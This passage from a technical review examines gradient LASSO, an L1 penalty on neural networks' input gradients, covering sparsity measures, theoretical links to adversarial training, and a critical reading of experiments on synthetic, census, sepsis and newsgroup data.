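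However, the start of training is a poor time to measure this penalty, because an untrained network's predictions are often close to uniform, where the uniform-guess gradient is close to zero. If p starts at 0.52 and training takes it to 0.9 while the log-odds gradient stays the same size, the penalty grows twentyfold. The raw penalty also varies between restarts. If a second random start has a raw penalty of 0.07, the rule halves λ_∇ to 100, and the two runs then minimise different losses for the rest of training.

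A penalty that starts at ten or a hundred times the cross-entropy need not prevent learning. When predictions are close to uniform, halving every logit halves both p − ½ and the log-odds gradient, so the penalty falls to a quarter. The improvement in cross-entropy over uniform predictions falls only to about half. In principle, therefore, shrinking the logits enough will always make the improvement exceed the penalty, but the predicted probabilities will then be very close to ½.

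The rule still requires choosing a ratio, and the supplement does not explain how Ross and colleagues chose theirs. For the earlier penalty based on expert annotations, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* recommends raising the strength until the two terms are about equal, which is where test accuracy peaked in its experiments. It advises against relying on validation accuracy when the validation data may contain the same misleading cues as the training data. The same objection applies to a sparsity penalty intended to expose such cues.

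### Why the gradients do not reach exact zero

LASSO produces exact zeros because its solution moves each weight towards zero and stops if it gets there. Ross and colleagues trained most of their networks with Adam, a standard optimiser that has no rule for stopping at zero.

Suppose the small network above is trained by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, and the other parameters stay fixed. Each step lowers a positive w₂ by 0.038, however small w₂ already is. After five steps w₂ is about 0.010. The sixth step takes it past zero to −0.028, the seventh returns it to 0.010, and it keeps alternating between these two values. A smaller learning rate makes the oscillation smaller, but w₂ would land on zero only by coincidence. Soft-thresholding would have set w₂ to zero at the sixth step.

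Adding soft-thresholding to the optimiser would not fully solve the problem, because it acts on individual weights, while each entry of an input gradient is a sum of products of weights over the units that are on at that example. Every example shares the same weights. Suppose increasing a feature by 1 raises the log-odds by 1 through one ReLU unit and lowers them by 1 through another. The feature's gradient is then zero at an example where both units are on and 1 at an example where only the first is on. Shrinking the first unit's weight reduces the gradient at the second example but makes it nonzero at the first. Thresholding could make both gradients zero by removing all the feature's weights, but then the network could not use the feature for any example.

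### Measuring approximate sparsity

*The Neural LASSO* measures sparsity with the effective number of features, D_eff. This is the number of features whose absolute gradient is at least a tenth of the largest for that example, averaged over all examples. For the gradient (1.0, 0.3, 0.09, 0.01), the cut-off is 0.1 and the count is 2.

The other two measures avoid a cut-off by summarising how unequal the entries are. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use the Gini index, which economists apply to incomes. For absolute values a₁ to a_D, it is

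G = Σ_i Σ_j |a_i − a_j| / (2D Σ_i a_i)

In the example, the differences add up to 6.36 when each pair counts twice, and the entries add up to 1.4, so G = 6.36/(2 · 4 · 1.4) = 0.57. The index is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 − 1/D when only one is nonzero.

Hoyer sparsity compares the L1 norm with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares:

(√D − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√D − 1)

Here the norms are 1.4 and 1.048, so the result is (2 − 1.336)/(2 − 1) = 0.66. The measure is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero.

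The next table applies all three measures to some other gradients.

| Gradient | D_eff | Gini index | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.3, 0.09, 0.01) | 2 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| The same, with four zeros added | 2 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| One entry of 1 and 999 entries of 0.09 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 35 equal entries and 4,965 zeros | 35 | 0.993 | 0.93 |
| 350 equal entries and 4,650 zeros | 350 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

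D_eff is the easiest to interpret because it approximates the length of the list a person would read. But it ignores everything below the cut-off. In the third row it counts one feature, although the other 999 together have 90 times as much gradient. The cut-off is also arbitrary. For the gradient in the first row, a cut-off of 0.67 of the largest entry gives one feature, 0.05 gives three and 0.01 gives all four. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* often used 0.67 when displaying explanations, which typically kept 2–5% of the entries. Its displays therefore look sparser than D_eff would suggest.

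Averaging over examples also hides variation between them. A D_eff of 35 could mean 35 features for every example, or 5 for half the examples and 65 for the rest.

The Gini index and Hoyer sparsity account for the small entries, but adding irrelevant inputs raises both scores, as the second row shows. Chalasani and colleagues had a related problem with MNIST, where most pixels are black and even an ordinary network's explanations score highly, so they reported the increase over an ordinary network instead of the score itself. Even an increase can be hard to interpret with thousands of inputs. Between the last two rows, the explanation becomes ten times as long, but the Gini index falls by only 0.06.

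All three measures ignore the overall size of the gradient. This is useful for judging gradient LASSO, because a network can lower the penalty just by shrinking its logits. The number of entries below a fixed threshold, however, depends on the gradient's size. In the first row, one of the four entries is below a threshold of 0.05, but halving the gradient puts two below it, although the relative importance of the features is unchanged.

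Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, 2026) used fixed thresholds to study adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to raise its loss. They found the same trend when they measured Hoyer sparsity, so smaller gradients overall cannot fully explain their result.

The units of the inputs affect all of these measures. If a table records a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms, the corresponding gradient entry becomes a thousand times smaller and may disappear from the explanation, even though the predictions stay the same. Comparing gradients across features makes sense only if the features are on comparable scales.

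### Local and global sparsity cost the same

An average of L1 norms can be the same whether a network uses different features for different examples, always uses the same few, or spreads its gradient evenly. The table compares these three cases for two examples with two features each.

| Gradients at the two examples | Average L1 norm | Average squared L2 norm | D_eff | Features used at either example |
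|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) and (½, ½) | 1 | ½ | 2 | 2 |

The first pair is sparse locally but not globally, the second is sparse in both senses, and the third in neither. A squared L2 penalty favours spreading, so it favours the third pair. The L1 penalty favours neither spreading nor concentration, so the choice among the three depends on the fit to the data.

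If lactate predicts death for some patients and age predicts it for others, the first pattern lowers the cross-entropy most for a given amount of gradient. If lactate is the better predictor for everyone, the second pattern does. If the two features are exact copies, the second and third patterns give the same predictions and the same penalty, so the result depends on where training started. Ordinary LASSO has the same ambiguity with duplicated features.

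Lunk and colleagues interpret an average L1 gradient norm as a group penalty, with one group per example. They say it makes gradients entirely zero at many examples and sparse at the rest, which lie near the decision boundary. But the penalty alone does not favour this pattern either, since the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 0) also have an average norm of 1. For the pattern to arise, a classifier that is flat except near its boundary must also fit the data well.

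D_eff does not distinguish the first two patterns in the table, so a low value is not enough to support the claim by Ross and colleagues that their networks were "locally sparse without being globally sparse". Averaging the absolute gradients over all examples before counting does distinguish them, giving two features for the first pattern and one for the second.

Their plots of the sepsis network suggest a mixture of local sparsity and sparsity by feature. The same laboratory value had different associations with mortality in different groups of patients, so the network was not using one fixed set of weights for everyone. But a plot of the first layer showed that the weights on some inputs were small across the hidden units. Sparsity by feature is less flexible than local sparsity, but it is encouraging for faithfulness, because a network that gives an input almost no weight in its first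 layer cannot depend on it much for any patient, unless later layers amplify the small signal that remains.

### When the penalty is too strong

In the toy problem in Ross's thesis, gradients fell to zero near the edges of the training data, which illustrates the danger of a penalty that far exceeds the cross-entropy. The thesis does not explain why the gradients vanished there. One possible reason is that examples near the edges are often far from the boundary between the classes, so a constant prediction classifies them as well as a sloping one.

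By contrast, a penalty on the second derivatives with respect to the inputs behaved sensibly on the same problem, even when it was much larger than the cross-entropy. But computing second derivatives exactly multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of inputs, and the penalty would need a smoother activation function than ReLU, because ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

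A toy problem is only limited evidence, but it gives some reason for caution about the ratios in *The Neural LASSO*. If the cross-entropy comes first in the ratio, the newsgroup network began training with a penalty a hundred times its cross-entropy. It was also the only network whose predictions the penalty made clearly worse. Ross and colleagues suggest that sparsity does not suit that dataset, but too strong a penalty could also explain the worse predictions, and they did not report results for weaker ones.

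None of the three sparsity measures would show that a network had become flat. Dividing every entry of (1.0, 0.3, 0.09, 0.01) by a thousand leaves D_eff at 2, the Gini index at 0.57 and Hoyer sparsity at 0.66. If every entry is exactly zero, the Gini index and Hoyer sparsity are undefined, and D_eff counts all the features, because each is at least a tenth of the largest, which is also zero. Detecting flat regions requires reporting the size of the gradients as well as their sparsity, and testing the network's predictions away from the training examples.

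## What theory proves about L1 gradient penalties

Most theorems about L1 penalties on input gradients come from research on adversarial training, which lowers the loss at the worst input near each example. For small changes to the input, this is almost the same as adding an L1 gradient penalty, though a different one from the penalty in gradient LASSO. The theorems cover linear models, very wide two-layer networks and kernel models.

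### The first-order link with adversarial training

Suppose that every feature of an input x can change by at most ε. This is an L∞ bound on the vector of changes, δ. If ε is small, the loss changes by about the dot product of δ and the input gradient of the loss. Each term of this product is largest when the feature moves by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, so the largest rise is

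max L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

For example, let the gradient be (0.5, −0.2, 0) and ε be 0.1. The worst change raises the first feature by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, which adds 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 to the loss. This equals ε times the gradient's L1 norm, or 0.1 × 0.7. Changing the third feature does not affect the loss to first order.

Adversarial training therefore behaves, to first order, like ordinary training with a penalty of ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where L is the loss on the true label. Gradient LASSO instead penalises the gradient of the uniform-guess cross-entropy. In a two-class network, when the prediction is confident and correct, the gradient of L nearly vanishes but the uniform-guess gradient does not, as in the earlier table of targets. When the network gives the true class a probability of only 0.1, both are large, at 0.9 and 0.4 times the log-odds gradient respectively. So adversarial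 training penalises mistakes most heavily, while gradient LASSO does this to confident predictions, whether right or wrong.

Gradient LASSO also has an adversarial interpretation. If we replace L in the derivation above with the uniform-guess cross-entropy, the worst change is the one that makes the network most certain, whatever the true label is. To first order, the gradient LASSO penalty is then λ_∇/ε times the rise in that cross-entropy. Unlike adversarial training, which guards against small changes that make the network wrong, gradient LASSO guards against those that make it more certain.

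### Choosing the norm by choosing the perturbation

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, generalise this derivation by giving each perturbation a cost h(δ), which they subtract from the loss at the perturbed input. To first order, the worst perturbation then adds

h*(∇ₓL) = max over δ of (δ · ∇ₓL − h(δ))

The function h* is the Fenchel conjugate of h. A strict bound is the special case where the cost is zero within the bound and infinite outside it. For the convex costs used here, taking the conjugate twice returns the original function, so one can start with the desired gradient penalty and work out which perturbations to train against.

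The table gives the pairs that Gong and colleagues derive, with the value of each penalty for the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0) when every constant is 0.1.

| Perturbations allowed | Penalty on the gradient | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature changes by at most 0.1 | 0.1 × L1 norm | 0.070 |
| Each patch of features changes by at most 0.1 in L2 norm (here the first two features form a patch) | 0.1 × sum of the patches' L2 norms | 0.054 |
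| Changes up to 0.1 are free, and larger ones have a quadratic cost | 0.1 × L1 norm + 0.1 × squared L2 norm | 0.099 |
| Changes have a quadratic cost, and only the first feature can change | 0.1 × square of the first entry | 0.025 |

The patch penalty encourages the gradient to vanish over whole regions of an image instead of at scattered pixels. The third penalty is the elastic net, which statisticians use to make LASSO's choice of features more stable. The fourth gives each feature its own weight, and Gong and colleagues use it to align gradients with records of where experts look. If the weights come from the table in *Right for the Right Reasons*, where an expert marks irrelevant features, the fourth penalty becomes a squared penalty like that paper's, but on the gradient of the true-label loss. The adversary can then change only the marked features.

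Gong and colleagues also bound the error of the first-order approximation. If moving the input by one unit changes the loss gradient by at most s, a perturbation of L2 length ε gives an error of at most sε²/2. An L∞ limit of ε allows much longer perturbations. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values, so changing every value by ε gives a perturbation of L2 length about 55ε and makes the error bound 3,072 times larger. The bound also doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, because their gradients jump and no finite s exists.

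A smaller problem is in how Gong and colleagues write the penalty in terms of ∇p, the gradient of the true class's probability. They multiply ∇p by p, but they should divide it by p, because the gradient of −log p is −∇p/p. The two versions differ by a factor of four at p = 0.5 but agree as p approaches 1, which is the case Gong and colleagues go on to use. The table does not depend on this step.

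### Linear models, where the relation is exact

For linear models, no approximation is necessary. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and write the loss as g(−y w·x), where g never decreases. Logistic regression has g(z) = log(1 + exp(z)). Whatever x is, the worst change within the bound lowers y w·x by ε‖w‖₁. As Chalasani and colleagues show, the adversarial loss is therefore exactly

g(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x)

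Ordinary LASSO adds the L1 norm of the weights to the loss, but here the norm is inside the loss, so its effect depends on the example. The table uses the earlier weights, 2 and −0.5, with ε = 0.1 and a true label of +1.

| Log-odds of the true class | Ordinary loss | Exact rise in the loss | First-order estimate | LASSO penalty of strength ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 0.189 | 0.183 | 0.25 |
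| 1 | 0.313 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0019 | 0.0017 | 0.25 |

The LASSO penalty is the same for every example, but the adversarial penalty almost disappears where the model is confident and correct. As a result, adversarial training does not always keep the L1 norm small, even in a linear model. Suppose that for some weight vector w, the margin y w·x exceeds ε‖w‖₁ on every training example. Doubling the weights doubles both sides of this inequality and lowers the loss, so the weights can grow indefinitely. Adversarial training limits the L1 norm only relative to the margin.

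Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for one-layer models with a convex loss, the exact rise equals the largest L1 norm of the Integrated Gradients attributions between x and any input within the bound. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line between two inputs and multiplies each entry by the change in that feature. In the second row of the table, the first feature contributes 0.059 and the second 0.015. The formula is exact over a finite distance because it uses these attributions instead of the gradient at a single point.

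In logistic regression, gradient LASSO adds λ_∇|p − ½|‖w‖₁ for each example. This term remains separate from the loss and approaches half of an ordinary LASSO penalty as predictions become confident, so it stops the weights from growing without limit. But when the classes are equally common and there is no intercept, a very large λ_∇ forces all the weights close to zero. There, halving every weight quarters the penalty, whatever the direction of w, so increasing λ_∇ further shrinks the whole weight vector without removing more features. A stronger LASSO penalty, by contrast, eventually removes them all.

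### How adversarial training shrinks weak features

The main theorem of Chalasani and colleagues, their Theorem 3.1, describes which weights of a linear model shrink during adversarial training. It makes three assumptions:

- The loss has the form g(−y w·x), where g is convex and never decreases. The logistic and hinge losses both qualify.
- Each feature has been shifted so that its averages in the two classes are a_i and −a_i. The size of a_i is the feature's strength, and its sign gives the direction of the association with the label.
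- The features in question are independent of all the others once the label is known.

The theorem concerns one step of stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, on a random example that the adversary has perturbed. For a single feature with a nonzero weight w_i, the expected change Δ_i satisfies

sign(w_i) · Δ_i ≤ G · (sign(w_i) · a_i − ε)

The left side is positive if the weight grows in size and negative if it shrinks. G is the average slope of the loss at the perturbed examples. For logistic regression, G is the average probability that the model assigns to the wrong label on those examples.

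Suppose that G is 0.3, ε is 0.1 and the weight has the correct sign. If the feature's strength is 0.05, the expected change is at most 0.3 × (0.05 − 0.1) = −0.015, so the weight shrinks. Without the adversary, the upper limit would be +0.015, and the weight could grow. For a feature of strength 0.4, the upper limit is +0.09 even with the adversary. If the weak feature's weight has the wrong sign, it shrinks by at least 0.045, compared with 0.015 without the adversary.

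The bound on perturbations thus acts as a threshold on feature strength, much as λ does in soft-thresholding. But a weight at zero does not stay there. If w_i is exactly zero, the theorem gives an expected change of G·a_i, with no ε term. The weak feature's weight would therefore move from zero to 0.015 on average, and the next step would move it back by about the same amount.

Chalasani and colleagues analyse single steps because they found the final optimum hard to describe. For logistic regression, however, zero is an optimal value for the weights of any group of features that are independent of the rest given the label and each have a strength |a_i| of at most ε. When these weights are all zero, moving one of them away from zero raises the expected adversarial loss at a rate of at least G(ε − |a_i|), which is never negative. The rates for several weights add up, and the loss is convex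 in the weights, so moving any of the group's weights away from zero cannot lower the loss. Adversarial training can therefore have exact zeros at its optimum even if gradient descent only hovers around them.

The independence assumption matters because a feature can be useful without being associated with the label. If one feature is the label plus noise and another is the noise alone, the second has a strength of zero, but subtracting it from the first recovers the label. These two features depend on each other even when the label is known, so the theorem applies to them only as a group and uses their average strength, weighted by the absolute values of their weights. With weights of 1 and −1, the average is 0.5, and both weights can grow if ε is smaller than that.

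In one-layer models, sparse weights give sparse attributions. Chalasani and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients divides the change in the output among the features in proportion to each weight times the change in its feature, so a feature with zero weight receives zero attribution. They extend the theorem only partly to more than two classes and expect the analysis of deep networks to be "quite difficult". They also measured sparser attributions in deep image classifiers, but their theorem does not explain that result.

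### Two-layer networks with unlimited data

Lunk and colleagues prove a result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. With n training examples, these networks minimise

(average loss) + ε_n T_n(f) + λ_n · ½ Σ_j (a_j² + ‖w_j‖₂²)

f is the network's output before any conversion to a probability, and w_j and a_j are the weights into and out of unit j. The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. T_n is the average, over the examples, of the furthest f can move in the wrong direction when each feature changes by at most ε_n, divided by ε_n. The wrong direction is up for an example labelled 0 and down for an example labelled 1. As ε_n shrinks, T_n approaches the average L1 norm of the gradient of f.

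With cross-entropy, f is the log-odds, so this penalty gives the log-odds gradient the same weight at every example, however certain the network is. The penalties of gradient LASSO and adversarial training do depend on the network's certainty. The objective is the same as that of adversarial training for the loss |f − y| and is a variant of it for cross-entropy.

The theorem lets the data and the number of hidden units, m_n, grow without limit while ε_n and λ_n shrink to zero. The bound ε_n must shrink slowly enough that

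log(n)^1.5 / (ε_n √n) and 1 / (ε_n √m_n)

both go to zero. The ratio λ_n/ε_n must approach a positive constant α, so that neither penalty outlasts the other. Lunk and colleagues give the example of m_n = n and ε_n = λ_n = n^(−1/3), which makes ε_n 0.1 for a thousand examples and 0.01 for a million.

Under these conditions, and some assumptions about the data, a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a Bayes classifier, meaning a function with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such functions, the limit minimises

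(average L1 norm of ∇f) + α · (complexity of f)

The complexity of f is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a network of unlimited width can represent f. For a linear function with weights w, the whole expression is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, so the L1 part favours weights of zero, much as LASSO does.

This limit may be far from any practical network. With the scaling used as an example, the first quantity that must approach zero is 5.7 for a thousand examples, 5.1 for a million and 1.5 for a trillion. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest value of the objective, or comes very close, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

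A more basic problem is that, in the limit, the L1 term only selects among Bayes classifiers, so it has no effect if the loss allows just one. The loss |f − y| can allow several, because where both labels are equally likely, every output between 0 and 1 has the same expected loss. The L1 term can then favour an output that changes with few features. Cross-entropy has only one best output at each input, the true log-odds. If data occur throughout the input space, as the theorem assumes, cross-entropy therefore allows only one Bayes classifier, and the limiting gradient is sparse only where the gradient of the true log-odds is.

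Lunk and colleagues illustrate the selection with points in a square, where both labels are equally likely in the central part. The decision boundary there ran mostly parallel to the axes with their L∞ penalty and roughly diagonally with the corresponding L2 penalty, so the choice of norm affects the gradient's direction. But they trained these networks with cross-entropy, so the effect must come from the penalty at a finite size rather than the selection in the limit.

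### From the limiting function to a network's gradient

The theorem establishes that the average absolute difference between the functions and their limit goes to zero. Lunk and colleagues do not state a result about the gradients of a finite network. This kind of convergence does not by itself control the gradients, because a function close to the limit can still have small ripples with steep slopes.

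Their proof does contain what is needed to rule out such ripples, because it shows that the weight decay term stays bounded as the networks grow. Each ReLU unit adds one kink to the function, and bounded weight decay limits the total change in slope across the kinks. The ripple described earlier, x − 0.016 sin(2πx/0.1), swings between slopes of about 0 and 2. Its slope changes by a total of about 4 per period, or 40 between x = 0 and x = 1. A ripple with half the height and half the period has the same slopes but a total change of 80. If ripples shrank to nothing while keeping their slopes, the weight decay term would therefore grow without limit.

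A standard compactness argument then shows that the gradients also converge on average, so a large enough two-layer network that nearly minimises the objective will have nearly the same gradient as the limiting function at most inputs. This goes beyond what the theorem states, but it does not establish how large the network must be for its gradients to be accurate, or guarantee exact zeros in them. With cross-entropy, weight decay alone should lead to the same limit, so the result cannot be attributed to the L1 term.

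The theorem also doesn't cover binary features, because it requires data throughout a continuous region. In the earlier example, the log-odds are flat where the word's feature is 0 or 1 and steep in between, where there is no data.

### Selecting features for the whole dataset

For kernel models, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples, *Nonparametric sparsity and regularization* (2012) proposes a penalty that favours functions with most partial derivatives close to zero. The paper measures each feature's importance by the root mean square of its partial derivative across the examples, and the penalty is the sum of these values. A feature adds nothing to the penalty only if its derivative is zero at every example.

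Suppose a dataset has two examples with two features each. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each feature has a root mean square gradient of 0.71 and the kernel penalty is 1.41. If both gradients are (1, 0), the kernel penalty is 1. The kernel penalty therefore favours global sparsity, whereas the gradient LASSO penalty is the same for both patterns.

The paper proves that, with suitably chosen penalties and enough data, the selected features include all the relevant ones with high probability. It does not prove that every irrelevant feature is excluded. A feature counts as relevant if it matters anywhere in the data, so if one patient's prediction depends on only two of ten selected laboratory values, the theorem does not identify which two.

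The kernel method also penalises the norm of the function, a measure of its complexity. In these models, a function with a small norm cannot have a large derivative anywhere, so the norm penalty keeps the function from being flat at the training examples and very steep between them.

### What is missing for deep networks

Lunk and colleagues and *Nonparametric sparsity and regularization* both combine a gradient penalty with a limit on complexity. A gradient penalty alone cannot rule out a network that is flat only at the training examples, and Ross and colleagues used theirs without a penalty on the weights. Their networks were finite, and gradient descent may have kept them fairly smooth, but neither point proves that they avoided this problem.

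Lunk and colleagues write that their mathematical framework does not yet exist for deeper feedforward networks. They expect their result to extend to deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, because a suitable measure of complexity exists for them. The extension would still describe only the function that networks approach in the limit. A practical guarantee would also need a bound on the gradient's error at a given network size.

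Some theorems about sparse neural networks concern prediction error rather than whether the network selects the relevant features. Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, study a network built to combine functions of a few single features. They prove that the number of examples needed to predict well grows in proportion to the number of selected features, but only logarithmically with the number available. Prediction error can be low even if the network selects a feature that merely correlates with the relevant one.

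For one-layer models, theory explains why adversarial training shrinks the weights of weak features, and for kernel models it supports selecting features for a whole dataset. None of these theorems guarantees that a deep network's gradient at a particular example identifies the features its prediction depends on. Gradient LASSO is meant to give a different, shorter list of features for each example, and the evidence that it does so is experimental.

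## Experiments on tables, text and time series

In 2017, Ross and colleagues tested gradient LASSO on three tables, one collection of text and two sets of images. For the tables and text, they used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units. They trained it without a penalty, with an L1 penalty on its weights, and with the gradient LASSO penalty. All three versions also used dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. For comparison, they fitted logistic regression with and without an L1 penalty on its weights.

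The synthetic table has 49 features and is described below. The census table has 89 features, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The sepsis table has 47 features, which combine demographic facts with readings from four-hour periods in intensive care. The task is to predict death in hospital. The text consists of posts from an atheist newsgroup and a Christian newsgroup, with 5,000 features that record which words each post contains.

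Each cell below gives the AUC on held-out data, followed by the effective number of features (D_eff). The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Synthetic | Census income | Sepsis | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.498, 32 | 0.904, 13 | 0.809, 29 | 0.891, 1,789 |
| Logistic regression, L1 on weights | 0.498, 5 | 0.905, 10 | 0.807, 23 | 0.798, 38 |
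| Network, no penalty | 0.943, 8 | 0.905, 35 | 0.708, 35 | 0.900, 4,167 |
| Network, L1 on weights | 0.961, 5 | 0.910, 15 | 0.816, 27 | 0.862, 269 |
| Network, gradient LASSO | 0.994, 2 | 0.910, 9 | 0.827, 20 | 0.820, 35 |

Gradient LASSO has the lowest feature count on every dataset and the highest or tied-highest AUC on all but the newsgroups. But on the three real datasets, its advantage over logistic regression with an L1 penalty is small. Its explanations have 9, 20 and 35 features, against 10, 23 and 38 for logistic regression, and its AUC is higher by 0.005, 0.020 and 0.022. A user who chooses gradient LASSO for this gain gives up a model whose weights show exactly how it predicts.

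The paper gives one result per model, with no repeated runs or error bars. It also reports results at only one strength of each penalty, so the table can't show which method would predict best for a given number of features.

On the sepsis data, the L1 norm of the network's weights was 740 without a penalty, 360 with gradient LASSO and 32 with the weight penalty. Gradient LASSO restrained the weights somewhat, but far less than the weight penalty did. This matters because the theorems on two-layer networks and kernel models rely on a limit on complexity to rule out functions that are flat only at the training examples.

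### A synthetic task with a known answer

Ross and colleagues built the synthetic dataset to test whether their method recovers the true explanation. They drew all 49 features from a standard normal distribution. Six of the features indicate the region, and they added 10 to one of the six to mark each example's region. Each region has its own pair of relevant features, and the label is the sign of their product.

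Suppose the pair for the first region is features 7 and 12, with values 0.5 and −2. The product is −1, so the label is negative, and it becomes positive if either feature changes sign. A positive value of feature 7 occurs equally often with each label, so logistic regression does no better than guessing.

A D_eff of 2 is close to what a correct network should give. If the log-odds in a region were proportional to the product ab, their gradient would be proportional to (b, a). Both entries would count unless one was more than ten times the other, and with normally distributed features the average count would be 1.87. The unpenalised network had a D_eff of 8, so it was responding noticeably to features irrelevant to the label.

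A count of two does not show which two features have the large gradient entries. The AUC of 0.994 is some evidence that they are the relevant ones, since a network could hardly rank examples so well without using the right pair in every region. But D_eff compares each entry only with the largest one at the same example. The label is constant within each quadrant of the two relevant features, so the network's output can be almost flat away from the axes. The largest entries there could be small residual values on irrelevant features.

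The paper's plot of gradients in one region suggests that the penalised network identifies the correct pair of features there. The network's gradients lie mostly along one or the other of the two relevant axes, as they should near a boundary where only one feature is about to change sign. The paper does not report the share of examples at which the two largest gradient entries belong to the correct pair, which would be a more direct measure.

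If the six pairs do not overlap, the best possible classifier without the region indicators would rank examples by how many of the six products are positive, and its AUC would be 0.73. A network that reaches 0.994 must therefore use the indicators. Each of its predictions depends on at least three inputs, the two relevant features and an indicator, but its gradients typically single out only two.

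This follows from the design of the task. An indicator is near 10 in its own region and near 0 elsewhere, so a small change to it never moves an example to another region, and the true label's derivative with respect to it is zero. Moving the 10 from one indicator to another, however, changes which pair of features decides the label. Two features are therefore the right answer if the goal is to find what matters within a region, but not if the goal is to find every input on which the prediction depends, even though the network has learned the task almost perfectly.

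The gain in AUC from 0.943 to 0.994 is good evidence that the penalty can improve predictions when few features matter for each example. But this dataset was designed to have that property, and real data may not have it.

### Sepsis

On the sepsis data, gradient LASSO raised the network's AUC from 0.708 to 0.827 and lowered the feature count from 35 to 20. But the unpenalised network is a weak baseline. Ross and colleagues note that it overfits, and logistic regression has an AUC 0.101 higher. Most of the improvement therefore comes from preventing overfitting, which a penalty on the weights does nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.816.

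The remaining difference of 0.011 may be noise. With a thousand independent test examples in each class, an AUC of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.009, and different random starts add more variation. Several four-hour periods can come from one patient, so the examples are not fully independent and the true standard error is larger. Comparing models on the same test data cancels part of the error, but the paper does not report enough to tell how much.

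The clinical interpretation of the gradients is a more distinctive result. Many laboratory values can be dangerous either above or below their normal range. For example, raising blood sodium should lower the predicted risk when sodium is too low and increase the risk when it is too high. The gradient of the risk with respect to sodium should therefore change sign in or near the normal range. Logistic regression cannot represent this, because its weight on sodium has the same sign for every patient.

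Ross and colleagues plotted the gradients for several laboratory values against the values themselves. Outside the normal range, gradient LASSO often gave an association with mortality that varied smoothly with the value. The weight-penalised network behaved more like logistic regression, and its gradients generally kept the same sign even where this made no clinical sense. The gradients of the unpenalised network had less visible structure.

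These plots are evidence only that the patterns are plausible, and the researchers themselves judged the patterns clinically sensible, based on selected plots. The paper reports no ratings by clinicians and no test of whether changing a value by a realistic amount changes the prediction as its gradient implies. An explanation that uses 20 of the table's 47 features is also not short.

### Newsgroup posts

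The newsgroup result is the opposite of the sepsis result. Gradient LASSO cut the feature count from 4,167 to 35, but the AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.820, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 10% to 18%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which describes performance as "comparable across datasets and architectures", or with the introduction, which claims shorter explanations "at no cost to accuracy". The results section does acknowledge that gradient LASSO does "much worse" here than the unpenalised network or logistic regression.

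The results of all five models are consistent with the researchers' explanation that sparsity does not suit this dataset. AUC tends to fall as the number of features falls, regardless of the model or penalty, from 0.900 with 4,167 features to 0.891 with 1,789, 0.862 with 269, and about 0.81 with 35 to 38. The evidence about a post's origin seems to be spread over many words, each contributing a little.

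With explanations of roughly the same length, gradient LASSO beats logistic regression by 0.820 to 0.798. But logistic regression uses the same 38 words for every post, so a person could read the whole model, whereas the 35 words gradient LASSO uses can change from post to post. The paper does not report how many different words gradient LASSO uses across all posts.

Many of those words may not be in the post, since any short post lacks most of the 5,000 words. The gradient entry for an absent word describes how the output would change if the word began to appear. A common remedy, InputXGradient, multiplies each gradient entry by the feature's value, so every absent word gets zero. The resulting list would be shorter but would leave out any influence of a word's absence.

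### Expected gradients and a comparison with repeats

A later experiment with medical data includes repeated runs, which the 2017 study lacks. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors*, propose penalising attributions other than gradients during training. They object that a feature with a small gradient can still strongly affect the output. They also point out that an L1 penalty can be lower for a model that gives many features small weights than for one that relies on a single feature, if the total is smaller.

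Their alternative attribution, called expected gradients, extends Integrated Gradients, whose line to each example starts from a reference input that the user has to choose. Expected gradients instead averages over references x′ from the training data:

EG_i(x) = average over x′ and α of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

where α is a random number between 0 and 1 that picks a point on the line from x′ to x.

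In the earlier example, the log-odds are −4 when a word is absent and +4 when it is present, with a derivative of zero at both values. For a post that contains the word, the line to a reference without it passes through the steep section, and the average gradient along that line is 8. A reference that also contains the word contributes zero. If half the training posts contain the word, the expected gradient is 4, while the ordinary gradient is zero. A penalty on the expected gradient would act on the dependence that gradient LASSO misses.

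An accurate average requires many gradients, but training can use only a few because errors tend to cancel across batches. Erion and colleagues report in a revised version of the work, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, that one random reference per example is enough. They also trained models to stop depending on one of two correlated features and found that penalising expected gradients removed the dependence more effectively than penalising ordinary gradients.

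Erion and colleagues average the absolute expected gradients of each feature over all examples and reward a high Gini index of these averages. A network cannot lower this penalty merely by shrinking its logits. But because the penalty uses averages over all examples, it encourages global sparsity, where the network relies on few features across the whole dataset.

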